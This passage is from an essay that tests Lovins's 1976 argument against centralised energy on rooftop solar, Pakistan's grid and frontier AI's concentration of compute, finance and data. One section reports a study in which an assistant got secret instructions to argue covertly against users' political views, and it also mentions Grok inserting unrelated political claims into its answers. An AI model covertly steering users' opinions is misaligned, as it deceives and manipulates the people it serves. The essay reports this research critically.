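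Some remote control of home solar systems is useful. Germany has more than three million of these systems, and the think tank Agora Energiewende argues that grid operators must be able to control their output from a distance. Otherwise, on a sunny afternoon with little demand, they could push more power into the grid than it can take. But remote access could also let an attacker cause a sudden loss of supply, which is dangerous too. A 2025 study by the consultancy DNV for the trade association SolarPower Europe concluded that an attacker who gained control of 3 gigawatts of solar capacity could seriously disturb Europe's grid. More than a dozen Western and Chinese manufacturers each had remote access to more capacity than that.

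Reuters reported in May 2025 that inverters in the United States and elsewhere had been switched off from China in November 2024. The incident led to a dispute between the Chinese manufacturer Deye and Sol-Ark, an American supplier that sold Deye's equipment under its own brand. Reuters could not establish how many inverters stopped working. Its report did not show that the Chinese government was involved, and a dispute over sales territory would be enough to explain the shutdown. Whatever the reason, the owners had bought and installed equipment that a company abroad could disable.

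In the same Reuters report, two people familiar with the matter said that American experts had taken apart some Chinese-made inverters and batteries and found communication devices, including cellular radios, that the product documents did not list. Such a radio could bypass the firewalls that utilities install to block outside contact. The sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. Nobody has shown publicly what the radios were for or that anyone used them to attack a grid, and an undocumented part may have an innocent explanation.

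Outsiders might also gain control. In 2025 the security company Forescout published 46 vulnerabilities in products from three leading solar manufacturers, Sungrow and Growatt of China and SMA of Germany. Some could have let an attacker take over many inverters at once. Buying inverters from a friendlier country would not remove this danger, which comes from connecting many machines to one service.

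Lithuania has tried to cut the connection instead. A law passed in 2024 bars Chinese manufacturers from remote access to solar, wind and storage sites above 100 kilowatts, but ordinary home systems are far below that threshold. Lovins's fourth step, about sabotage, needs revising. Scattered rooftop systems are hard to attack with a rifle, but a shared software service is a common point of failure, which he had no reason to foresee in 1976.

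### Pakistan's rooftop boom

In Pakistan, households and businesses adopted solar power largely without a government plan. Electricity prices had risen steeply, blackouts were common, and Chinese panels had become very cheap. The energy think tank Ember counted 17 gigawatts of panel imports in 2024, more than a third of the national grid's generating capacity. Factories put panels on their roofs, and farmers replaced diesel pumps with solar ones.

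Those who could afford it gained roughly the independence that Lovins had promised. They bought a little at a time, needed nobody's permission to start, and avoided the price rises and many of the power cuts.

The customers who stayed had to pay more of the grid's fixed costs, because Pakistan had signed long contracts that pay power stations for being available, whether or not anyone uses their electricity. Suppose ten equal customers share a fixed bill of 100 rupees, each paying 10. If three of them install panels and stop buying from the grid, the other seven must pay about 14.3 rupees each. The higher price gives the next customer a reason to leave. Lovins had described a similar spiral among American utilities in 1976, as evidence against large power stations.

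Most solar owners in Pakistan stay connected to the grid and draw on it at night, and many have sold their surplus power back to it at a generous price under the net metering scheme. The government estimated that the scheme had shifted costs of 159 billion rupees onto other customers by the end of 2024. In March 2025 a cabinet committee approved cutting the price paid to new sellers from 27 rupees per unit to 10.

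That estimate comes from a government that wanted to pay solar owners less, and earlier governments, not solar owners, were responsible for the expensive contracts. But the burden is real, and it falls on people who don't own a roof or can't afford panels. Batteries would let richer households rely on the grid even less. Pakistan's solar boom has made some people less dependent on the central supplier, while others remain just as dependent and pay more. Dividing the fixed costs more fairly could change this, but only a government or regulator can require it.

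### Does renewable energy make societies more democratic?

*Political power and renewable energy futures* (2018), by Matthew Burke and Jennie Stephens, considers the claim that distributed energy and distributed political power support each other. They conclude that renewable energy offers "a possibility but not a certainty" of a more democratic future. They note that large companies can own renewable plants too, and that a centralised renewable system could reproduce existing inequalities. Because the article is a critical review, it does not estimate how much a given amount of solar power changes a country's politics.

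Quantitative studies have mostly measured outcomes narrower than the spread of power, such as votes. In *From Green Users to Green Voters* (2013), Diego Comin and Johannes Rode asked whether installing solar panels made Germans more likely to vote Green. Greener voters are also more likely to buy panels, so a correlation alone would not show that panels change votes. New technologies tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and Comin and Rode used this pattern to predict how fast each area would adopt panels for reasons unrelated to its politics. They estimated that home solar systems caused a quarter of the rise in the Green vote between 1998 and 2009. This estimate depends on earlier adoption affecting later changes in the vote only through later adoption, which is hard to verify.

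Leah Stokes found a very different effect in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016), which studied Ontario after its government took decisions about where to put wind farms away from local councils. Stokes compared similar rural precincts with and without turbines, using the fact that wind conditions partly determine where developers build. The governing party lost between 4% and 10% of the vote in precincts with turbines. Wind power here led to the kind of siting conflict that Lovins had associated with large plants and mines.

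Both studies suggest that energy projects can change how people vote, which is different from changing who holds power. There is very little causal evidence on whether small-scale renewables make countries more democratic or their governments easier to hold to account. Countries do not adopt solar power at random, and rich democracies may already be more likely to support it. So many other things also shape a society's politics that any effect of its electricity supply would be difficult to isolate.

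### The miners' power to stop the system

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell reverses Lovins's argument, claiming that coal helped to create mass democracy because its supply was so concentrated. From the late nineteenth century, industrial countries depended on fuel that moved from a few coalfields along a few railway lines and through a few ports. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could stop it at any of these points, so a strike by a fairly small number of workers could paralyse a whole economy. Mitchell argues that this threat helped to win the vote, trade union rights and the beginnings of the welfare state.

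Mitchell argues that oil weakened the workers because extracting it takes fewer people, and they work above ground, where managers can supervise them. Pumps and pipelines replace many of the railwaymen, and a tanker can change course if workers at one port strike. He also argues that American planners encouraged western Europe to switch from coal to oil after the Second World War partly to reduce the power of the coal unions.

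Lovins thought it dangerous that a few people could turn off an energy system. Mitchell sees the same weakness as a source of democratic power when those few people are organised workers whose demands many others share. A country powered by rooftop panels would have no equivalent of the miners, because nobody could force a government to negotiate by switching off their own panels. Small energy systems may therefore make it easier for individuals to leave the shared system but harder for them to act together.

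Coal did not produce democracy by itself. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also ran on it, and both destroyed independent unions. Workers needed enough legal freedom or solidarity to use the power the industry's layout gave them. That power also depended on the lack of a substitute for coal. When British miners struck in 1984, the government had stockpiled large amounts of coal and could burn more oil, and the miners went back after a year without a settlement. Mitchell's argument is an interpretation of history and does not measure how much coal contributed to the progress towards democracy, but it still shows that centralisation does not always favour the people at the centre.

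Devices, ownership and control can therefore spread separately. A German villager could own part of a wind farm that a developer managed, and an American homeowner could own an inverter that a company in China could turn off. The miners, by contrast, owned neither the pits nor the coal but could shut the pits and stop the supply of coal.

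## Do Lovins's mechanisms appear in centralised frontier AI?

Frontier AI resembles the hard path most closely in its finances. A few companies spend huge sums and own most of the equipment. So far, though, investors have supplied the money willingly, and most of the political effects Lovins expected have appeared only in part.

### Has the need for capital led to compulsion?

The five American hyperscalers, which have the largest data-centre operations, are Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. By late October 2026 they had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet alone had committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta over $800 billion. About $1.3 trillion of the total was for future leases, some lasting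 30 years. The companies report their commitments differently, and some of the money is for things other than data centres, such as films and television.

These commitments stretch over decades, so they give little indication of spending in any one year. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) puts expected spending for 2026 alone at $745 billion.

Lovins thought compulsion would begin when an industry needed more capital than markets would supply. Utilities were already struggling to borrow in 1976, whereas the hyperscalers entered the AI boom with some of the most profitable businesses in history. But Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than they take in, and the industry borrows heavily. The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice last year's amount and about 8% of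 all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The Bank thinks AI's demand for capital may be raising interest rates around the world. If so, households and governments are paying more to borrow, which is a milder form of the diversion Lovins feared.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, also warned that the financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip-maker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on its chips. The Bank is concerned that trouble at one company could spread to many others, which is how bailouts usually begin. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, already raised the idea of public support in November 2025, when she suggested that the US government might guarantee loans for AI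 chips. She withdrew the remark within a day, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company did not want guarantees.

Subsidies, however, are common. Lovins and Locke count 37 "heavily lobbied" state governments that subsidise AI projects. But a tax exemption is far less coercive than the wartime powers proposed for energy in the 1970s, and the companies would probably build most of their data centres without it. AI therefore has the capital needs that Lovins described, but mostly without the compulsion. A crash could change that, because a government facing a wider financial crisis might feel it had to rescue the industry.

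### Who owns the chips?

Lovins also expected a few firms to end up in charge. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

No public register of chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or made, and converts them into H100 equivalents by comparing their maximum rated speeds. It then divides them among owners, assigning Google's and Amazon's own chips to the company that designed them. Nvidia's chips are harder to divide. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers provide roughly half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI splits that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending.

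Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of these were chips Google designed itself, which explains how the hyperscalers can own 71% of all AI compute while buying only about half of what Nvidia sells. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. That figure excludes smuggled chips, but smuggling on the scale researchers have estimated would not change the overall distribution much.

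These are estimates, and a chip's rated speed is only a rough guide to its usefulness. The trend may also be slowing, since Nvidia said other customers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026. But even if the estimates are off by several percentage points, five companies would still have most of the world's AI compute.

One reply is that competition between AI laboratories matters more than who owns the chips they use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others compete hard, and customers have gained a great deal. Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. An unchallenged monopolist would have had little reason to cut prices so fast.

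However, OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute. OpenAI's comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon. Google therefore supplies a company whose models compete with its own. This resembles Winner's example of the Chinese restaurants in Portland, where counting restaurants misses the person who owns several of them. A cloud company that has borrowed to build a data centre has limited power over its customers, because it badly needs their business. Still, even with low prices, there is more competition among the sellers of frontier models than among the owners of the machines that run them.

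### Who lives next to the data centres?

Meta's Hyperion project, a frontier data centre in Louisiana, could use as much electricity as the state of Connecticut, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*. The power lines, noise and water use are local, even though the AI's users may be anywhere.

Some of the financial risk is local too. If a utility builds a power station for a data centre that never opens, its other customers may have to pay for the station. Something similar happened in the 1970s, when the Washington Public Power Supply System began building five nuclear plants because forecasters expected demand to keep growing at 7% a year. It finished one, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. Some households in the Pacific Northwest are still paying for reactors that never produced electricity.

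Lovins and Locke report that electricity prices have recently risen by 16% in Illinois, 13% in Virginia and 12% in Ohio, all states with many data centres. That does not show that data centres caused the increases. In the same article, they estimate that new data centres accounted for only about a twentieth of the growth in American electricity use in 2024. Utilities have also been spending more on repairs and new lines, so the effect of AI on bills in any one state is hard to isolate.

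Lovins predicted that politically weak places would bear the burdens. Memphis fits his prediction, since Elon Musk's company xAI ran dozens of gas turbines there, at first without air permits, near mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had heavy industry. Loudoun County, Virginia, is a counterexample. It is among the richest counties in the United States, and it collects a large part of its tax revenue from one of the world's largest clusters of data centres.

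Residents have often fought back, sometimes successfully. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, found that opponents blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre, and the developer turned to a site outside the city's control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that New York was considering a one-year moratorium and that at least nine states had considered repealing their tax incentives. Regulators can also make developers carry more of the risk. After the utility AEP Ohio imposed stricter conditions on data centres in 2025, requests for connection fell from 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many were speculative.

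Lovins expected that the federal government would have to win such disputes, and it has begun to take sides in them. Lovins and Locke complain that some data centres are now being built as "critical defense facilities" on federal land, where local zoning has little force. But most projects still need local consent, so this mechanism is only partly present.

### What do users lose when a provider changes its mind, or fails?

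Lovins did not mind that he could not understand his pocket calculator, because he owned it. Users of a frontier system do not own it, though they may own the text it produces for them. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, a coding company, had to its Claude models, amid press reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers.

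An American electric utility generally has a legal duty to serve everyone in its area. AI providers have no such duty, so their customers are less secure in this respect than the utility customers Lovins worried about. They are more secure in that they can switch to a rival chatbot in minutes, while most people cannot change their electricity grid. Competition protects people who use AI for ordinary tasks more than those who have built software around one model or have a long history with one service.

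Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, is an extreme case of such a history. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that users may talk to the same character for months and that the company keeps every exchange on its servers. The company, once worth more than $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), and the chats became an asset to sell.

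The chats that Character.ai offered for sale included those of 2.1 million minors. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia proposed nine conditions to protect users' data, but the draft contract for bidders included none of them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition then agreed to pay $10 million, on terms that would transfer the chats without asking users again. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the only bidder then known was formed one day before the company chose it. By late November, 42 attorneys general were objecting that the company had promised never to sell its users' data.

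The final terms are better for users. On 2 December the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million, and that the service would continue. Disney separately won a licence to some of the company's technology, and certain legal claims, for $20 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the sale to Smirks and Pangs covers 21 million accounts. At $32 million, that is about $1.50 per account, including the brand and the models. 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026) reports that minors' accounts and data will not be transferred. A court still has to approve the sale.

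If the characters had run on users' own computers, the chats could have stayed there, and the company's creditors would have had much less to sell. This supports Lovins's argument about dependence. But Character.AI was small compared with Google or OpenAI, and smaller firms are more likely to go bankrupt. Dividing the same hosted service among a hundred small companies would have created a hundred archives of chats, each with a weaker owner. Users were dependent because of where their data was kept, and state officials defended them.

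### Do frontier laboratories need guards?

Lovins expected fragile grids and plutonium to bring guards, secrecy and surveillance. Frontier AI has some of the same fragility. In October 2025, a fault in an Amazon data-centre region in Virginia disrupted banks, messaging apps and many other services for much of a day. The fault was unrelated to AI, but AI companies use the same clouds. The Bank of England now warns that because financial firms share technologies and providers, one failure can affect many of them. Lovins worried about reactors that share a design for a similar reason.

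The comparison with plutonium works better for theft. A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would have the whole model without paying to train it. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter security for its most capable model, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, these limits give the company more time to notice a theft. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced fingerprint checks and was restricting which employees could discuss certain projects.

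Plutonium is in one way easier to account for than model weights, because an inspector can weigh it and find that some is missing, while copying a file leaves the original in place. Laboratories therefore have to watch the people and machines that can reach the weights, which could lead to the kind of background checks and informers that Russell Ayres feared for the nuclear industry. So far the burden has fallen on employees. Nobody has searched a city for stolen weights, and ordinary citizens have lost few liberties in the effort to protect the weights.

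Outsiders have lost some information, however. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models, fell from an average of 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The comparison is approximate because the researchers changed their questions and the list of companies. Commercial rivalry may also explain more of the secrecy than security does. Outsiders still find it harder to check what the companies are doing, so the protective secrecy that Lovins described is partly present, but the garrison state is not.

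### Has the industry captured the government?

The money, talent and exchange of staff that Lovins saw as sources of influence are all visible in American AI. In June 2025, the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer. A month later, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In August, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

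The contracts are tiny compared with $745 billion of annual spending, so the laboratories do not depend on state money as the nuclear industry largely did. Large technology companies lobbied for a ban on state AI laws, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strike it out. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The kind of influence Lovins described is present, but the Senate vote suggests that it can still fail when the public is paying attention.

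### Can a shared assistant change what people think?

Unlike an electricity company, an AI provider can use its product to spread a point of view, because it writes the hidden instructions that its assistant follows. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed at once, but a subtler attempt might be more dangerous, since millions of people could get the same slanted advice without knowing it.

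Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by building an assistant with features like ChatGPT's and recruiting registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and at the end of the eight weeks one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

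The researchers designed the study to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. They chose a policy on which few Americans have firm opinions and which fits easily into conversations about jobs and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Yet eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by only about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the true effect on that measure could be zero. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, covert argument had a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for open argument.

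Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen a mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never saw the argument. Those who did were not much more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably a weak argument, and people whose conversations gave more chances to mention basic income did not change their minds more.

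Covert persuasion also made users in the first group slightly more likely to find the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it, although they used it just as much during the study. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could catch a provider by regularly asking its assistant the same questions and looking for political changes in the answers. In a competitive market, a company that tried covert persuasion might lose customers.

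The experiment does not rule out a stronger effect. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a determined company could train a model to be persuasive, or feed it biased sources, and continue for years. Participants also knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material. Open persuasion is also a form of power. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that frontier models outperformed standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). But people have to be willing to have such a conversation, and only about 0.7% of the conversations on Velez and colleagues' platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections.

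A company promoting one policy would also gain less than the experiment suggests. The researchers argued against each participant's view, whereas a real campaign could win votes only from people who did not already agree with it. Even so, an effect of half a point might decide a close election if one assistant reached most of the voters. This way of exercising power is new and depends on centralisation, but on present evidence it has only a weak effect when hidden, and stronger attempts are easy to notice.

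### Are a few large firms easier to regulate?

AI experts regard concentrated power as a serious danger. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts gave power centralisation an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the three highest of the 24 risks. They estimated an 18% chance that it would lead to catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new measures. It was among the top three concerns of 23.5% of the experts, and only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher.

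These figures are expert opinions about a broad category, which included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as the concentration of power. A million deaths, the global collapse of democracy, or a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. The industry now spends several times that amount each year, so some experts may have had a much milder event in mind than others.

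The panel also gave an argument for centralisation. It held the developers of general-purpose models and the authorities that govern them most responsible for dealing with nearly every risk, and several members wanted to intervene early, at the source. A government can inspect a handful of companies, but nobody could inspect millions of private machines in the same way. One safeguard in a widely used model can also protect all its users.

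But a firm that is easy to find may still be hard to overrule. Forty-two attorneys general could pressure a bankrupt company worth $32 million. They would have a harder time with one that had promised to spend $1 trillion, employed the best engineers and supplied the government's own software. Saeri and colleagues add that a developer that slows down for safety loses out while everyone else benefits, so competition between the laboratories may make them cheaper for customers and harder to restrain. The experts expected practical measures by companies and governments to cut the chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers from 16.6% to 7%, but the chance of one from power centralisation only from 18% to 11%.

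## How much of AI's work can small local systems do?

Lovins estimated that only about 8% of American energy use in 1976 required electricity, yet electricity met 13% of the country's energy needs, and generating it took 29% of the fossil fuels. He thought that better lighting and similar savings could cut the 8% to about 5%. That share could then come from existing dams and from the cogeneration (electricity made as a by-product of factory steam) that industry could have ready by the mid-to-late 1980s. He thought a rich industrial country could in principle run without central power stations, though it would not necessarily want to.

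Much of what people ask of AI may not need a frontier system either. Asking one of the world's largest models to reword an email may be, in Lovins's comparison, like cutting butter with a chainsaw. If small models can do most such work, most AI use could move to machines that users own.

### A million questions for small models

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested this with just over a million queries in *Intelligence per Watt*, a study from Stanford University and the company Together AI that they later revised. Half a million were real prompts that people typed into ChatGPT. Another half a million were reasoning questions, many in mathematics and science, and about 38,500 were multiple-choice exam questions. Each query was a single question with a single answer and no follow-up.

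The researchers counted a model as local if it used no more than 20 billion weights at a time. This included models such as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, which activates only a fraction of its roughly 120 billion weights for each word but needs enough memory to hold them all. The researchers ran it on an Apple desktop with 128 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has.

Exam questions have an answer key, and for the reasoning questions an AI judge compared each response with a reference answer. Chat prompts have no single right answer, so the judge compared the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, and a win or a tie counted as success. Qwen3-235B is an open-weight model, so these scores do not show how local models compare with the best closed systems. One of the paper's appendices names the judge as GPT-4o, and another names it as Qwen3-235B.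 If the judge was Qwen3-235B, it was comparing the local model's chat replies with its own.

| Local model | Queries answered successfully |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.4% |
| The best local model for each query | 88.7% |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues got the study's headline figure, the 88.7% in the last row, by trying more than twenty local models and counting a query as answered if any of them succeeded. A real user would have to know in advance which model to ask. Choosing the model afterwards also counts lucky guesses as successes. If twenty models guessed at random on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time. The local models do far better than guessing, so luck cannot explain most of the result, but it probably explains some of the 17-point gap between the last two rows. It also helps explain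 why the pool of local models beat a pool of three frontier models on three of the four sets of questions.

The 71.4% for GPT-OSS-120B is therefore a better guide to what one person could get from one model. It averages very different scores: 88.9% on chat, 64.9% on the reasoning questions and 51.5% on the harder, graduate-level exam. For everyday chat, a single local model did about as well as a much larger one. For reasoning, even the pooled result is uncertain, because the main text reports that 88.3% of the questions could be answered by at least one local model, while an appendix gives 63%.

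Local models improved quickly. The best single model of 2023 answered 23.2% of the queries, and the best of 2024 answered 48.7%. Progress was much slower on the hardest reasoning questions, where the success rate rose from 3.3% to 4.7% in two years. The researchers had defined this level of difficulty as the questions that the models of 2025 could not solve, so the low score was partly a result of the definition. Still, about one in six questions in a sample fell into that level.

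### Does a smaller model have to be a local one?

Running a model at home uses more energy than running the same model in a data centre. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, had 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of the chip in the Apple desktop. Data-centre chips also finish sooner, so the gap in energy per answer was wider, at 1.6 to 7.4 times, depending on the chip and the model.

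Those figures come from handling one query at a time, which favours the home computer because a data centre can process many people's queries together. Processing 64 at once cut the energy per query by a factor of 11 to 20. For Qwen3-8B, the two advantages combined made the B200 about 28 times as efficient as the desktop.

Lovins calculated that roughly half of a household's electricity bill paid for distribution, including the lines, the meters and the people who read them. A rooftop solar collector avoided much of that cost. Sending a paragraph to a data centre, by contrast, costs almost nothing, so a local model saves little on distribution and loses the benefits of sharing a machine.

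The study's large savings come from hybrid routing, in which a program called a router sends easy queries to small models and hard ones to a large model. The researchers simulated a day with 80.2 million queries, using four small models on Apple desktops and Qwen3-235B in a data centre. A perfect router kept 80.7% of the queries local. It used 80% less energy and cost 74% less than sending every query to the large model. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time, which the researchers consider realistic, saved 64% of the energy and 59% of the cost.

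As they acknowledge, these savings come mainly from using smaller models rather than local machines. A cloud company could run the same small models in its own data centre, save even more energy and keep every customer. Frontier developers already match models to tasks. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, a model released in November 2026, recommends starting with another of the company's models, Claude Opus 5.5, for most everyday coding and office work.

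For Lovins, matching the energy source to the task also meant moving it closer to the user, because low-temperature heat is expensive to transport. A small AI model suited to a simple task doesn't need to run near its user. A society could stop wasting frontier models on emails and still depend on the same few companies for all its AI. Efficiency alone favours running small models in large data centres, so the case for local AI has to rest on who controls it.

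### Jobs with many steps

A chat reply is one step, but a piece of paid work may take dozens, and a mistake in one step can ruin the rest. Suppose a job has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and mistakes are independent of each other. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 0.9 to the power of 20, or 12%, of these jobs. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 67%. The second model is more than five times as likely to finish the job, though the two would look fairly similar on a test of single questions.

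The same arithmetic applies to estimates of how much work agents could hand to small models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, using software tools.) *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a new AI chip, cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls that three agent programs make to large ones. Serving a small model would cost a tenth to a thirtieth as much. But if 70% of calls suit a small model and the difficult ones are scattered at random, fewer than one in a thousand 20-call jobs could run without the large model. Difficult calls probably cluster in difficult jobs, so more jobs than that could stay local, but a user who needs a frontier system for one step in twenty still needs the company that runs it.

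The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole jobs. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, with a median working time of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. The work ranges from architecture and animation to data analysis and web apps, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

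When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Frontier models therefore differ widely too, with Anthropic's best model completing about twice as many projects as the next-best model in the table.

However, Xinzhiyuan (2026), in *AI打工大排行*, a Chinese press report on the index's July update, says that jobs that take people longer were not consistently harder for AI, as they usually are. Agents can also repair their mistakes. In the July tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client, checking the files against the brief and sending faulty work back. The 20-step example leaves out such checks, so it exaggerates how quickly small errors add up.

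Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could replace a whole profession. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that the institute expects of an employee. Small models may be well behind frontier models, which themselves still fall short of a competent colleague on some ordinary work.

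### How close do local models come?

Scale Labs' July 2026 ranking includes no small local models, so the comparison has to rely on shorter tasks. In an appendix, Saad-Falcon and colleagues report testing local models on 165 research-style questions that require tools (GAIA) and 80 jobs that involve typing commands into a computer (TerminalBench). The best local model, MiniMax-M2.5, succeeded on 14.2% of the GAIA questions and 37.5% of the TerminalBench jobs. On a data-centre machine with eight Nvidia chips, the same model scored only about two percentage points higher on each test, but it ran roughly eleven times as fast. At that ratio, a job that takes two hours in the data centre would take most of a day at home.

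This shows that an agent can run nearly as accurately on a good desktop as in a data centre. It doesn't measure the gap to the frontier, because the researchers tested no closed model on these tasks. Qwen3-235B, the large model in their routing simulation, scored just 5.5% on GAIA, so it is not a useful stand-in for a frontier system when the work involves tools.

Newer local models are much better. In October 2026 Meta released *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), an open-weight model designed for agents on home computers with 32 gigabytes of dedicated memory. It completed 51.7% of the tasks on a later version of TerminalBench, while the similarly sized Qwen3.6-27B completed 60.7%. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which led on that test in the summer of 2026. The test set-ups may have differed, but on these figures the better local model failed about three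 and a half times as often as the frontier model.

Difficulty alone does not explain where small models fail. Muse Glimmer solved 94.7% of the problems in a 2026 mathematics competition but only 23.5% of the tasks in a test of banking work. A competition problem is short and includes all the information needed to solve it. *Beyond Scaling* (2026), which argues that agents will move onto personal devices, makes a similar distinction. It says small models are already good enough for most of what a personal agent does, such as scheduling, summarising and passing requests between apps. It concedes a substantial gap in open-ended scientific reasoning, programming from vague instructions and tasks that need deep knowledge of the world.

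Larger open-weight models come closer to the frontier, trailing it by about four months on average according to Epoch AI, but they need far more memory than a small local system has. Fortune (2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.7 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, these weights would fill the memory of more than forty computers of the kind that runs Muse Glimmer.

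### Would a society of small models do better?

Small models, like human specialists, may be able to do things together that none could do alone. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose replacing one large general model with "societies" of small ones, each an expert in a narrow field. They argue that today's models reason deeply only in mathematics and coding, because those fields already have rigorous rules and definitions to learn from. In other fields, people would first have to write down the field's structure, for instance as a knowledge graph, a map of its concepts and how they relate. Software would turn this map into exercises for training a small model. A coordinating model would then divide each user's question into parts, send each part to the right specialist and combine the answers.

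Specialisation works for narrow tasks. *Exstill* cites a model with eight billion weights that learned to choose among more than ten thousand software tools and beat a model fifty times its size on a test of that skill. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), from researchers at Meta, notes that more agent systems are using small specialised models, because narrow work with tools needs reliability, speed and low cost more than general intelligence. The gap between 71.4% and 88.7% in the million-query study suggests that different small models can answer different queries.

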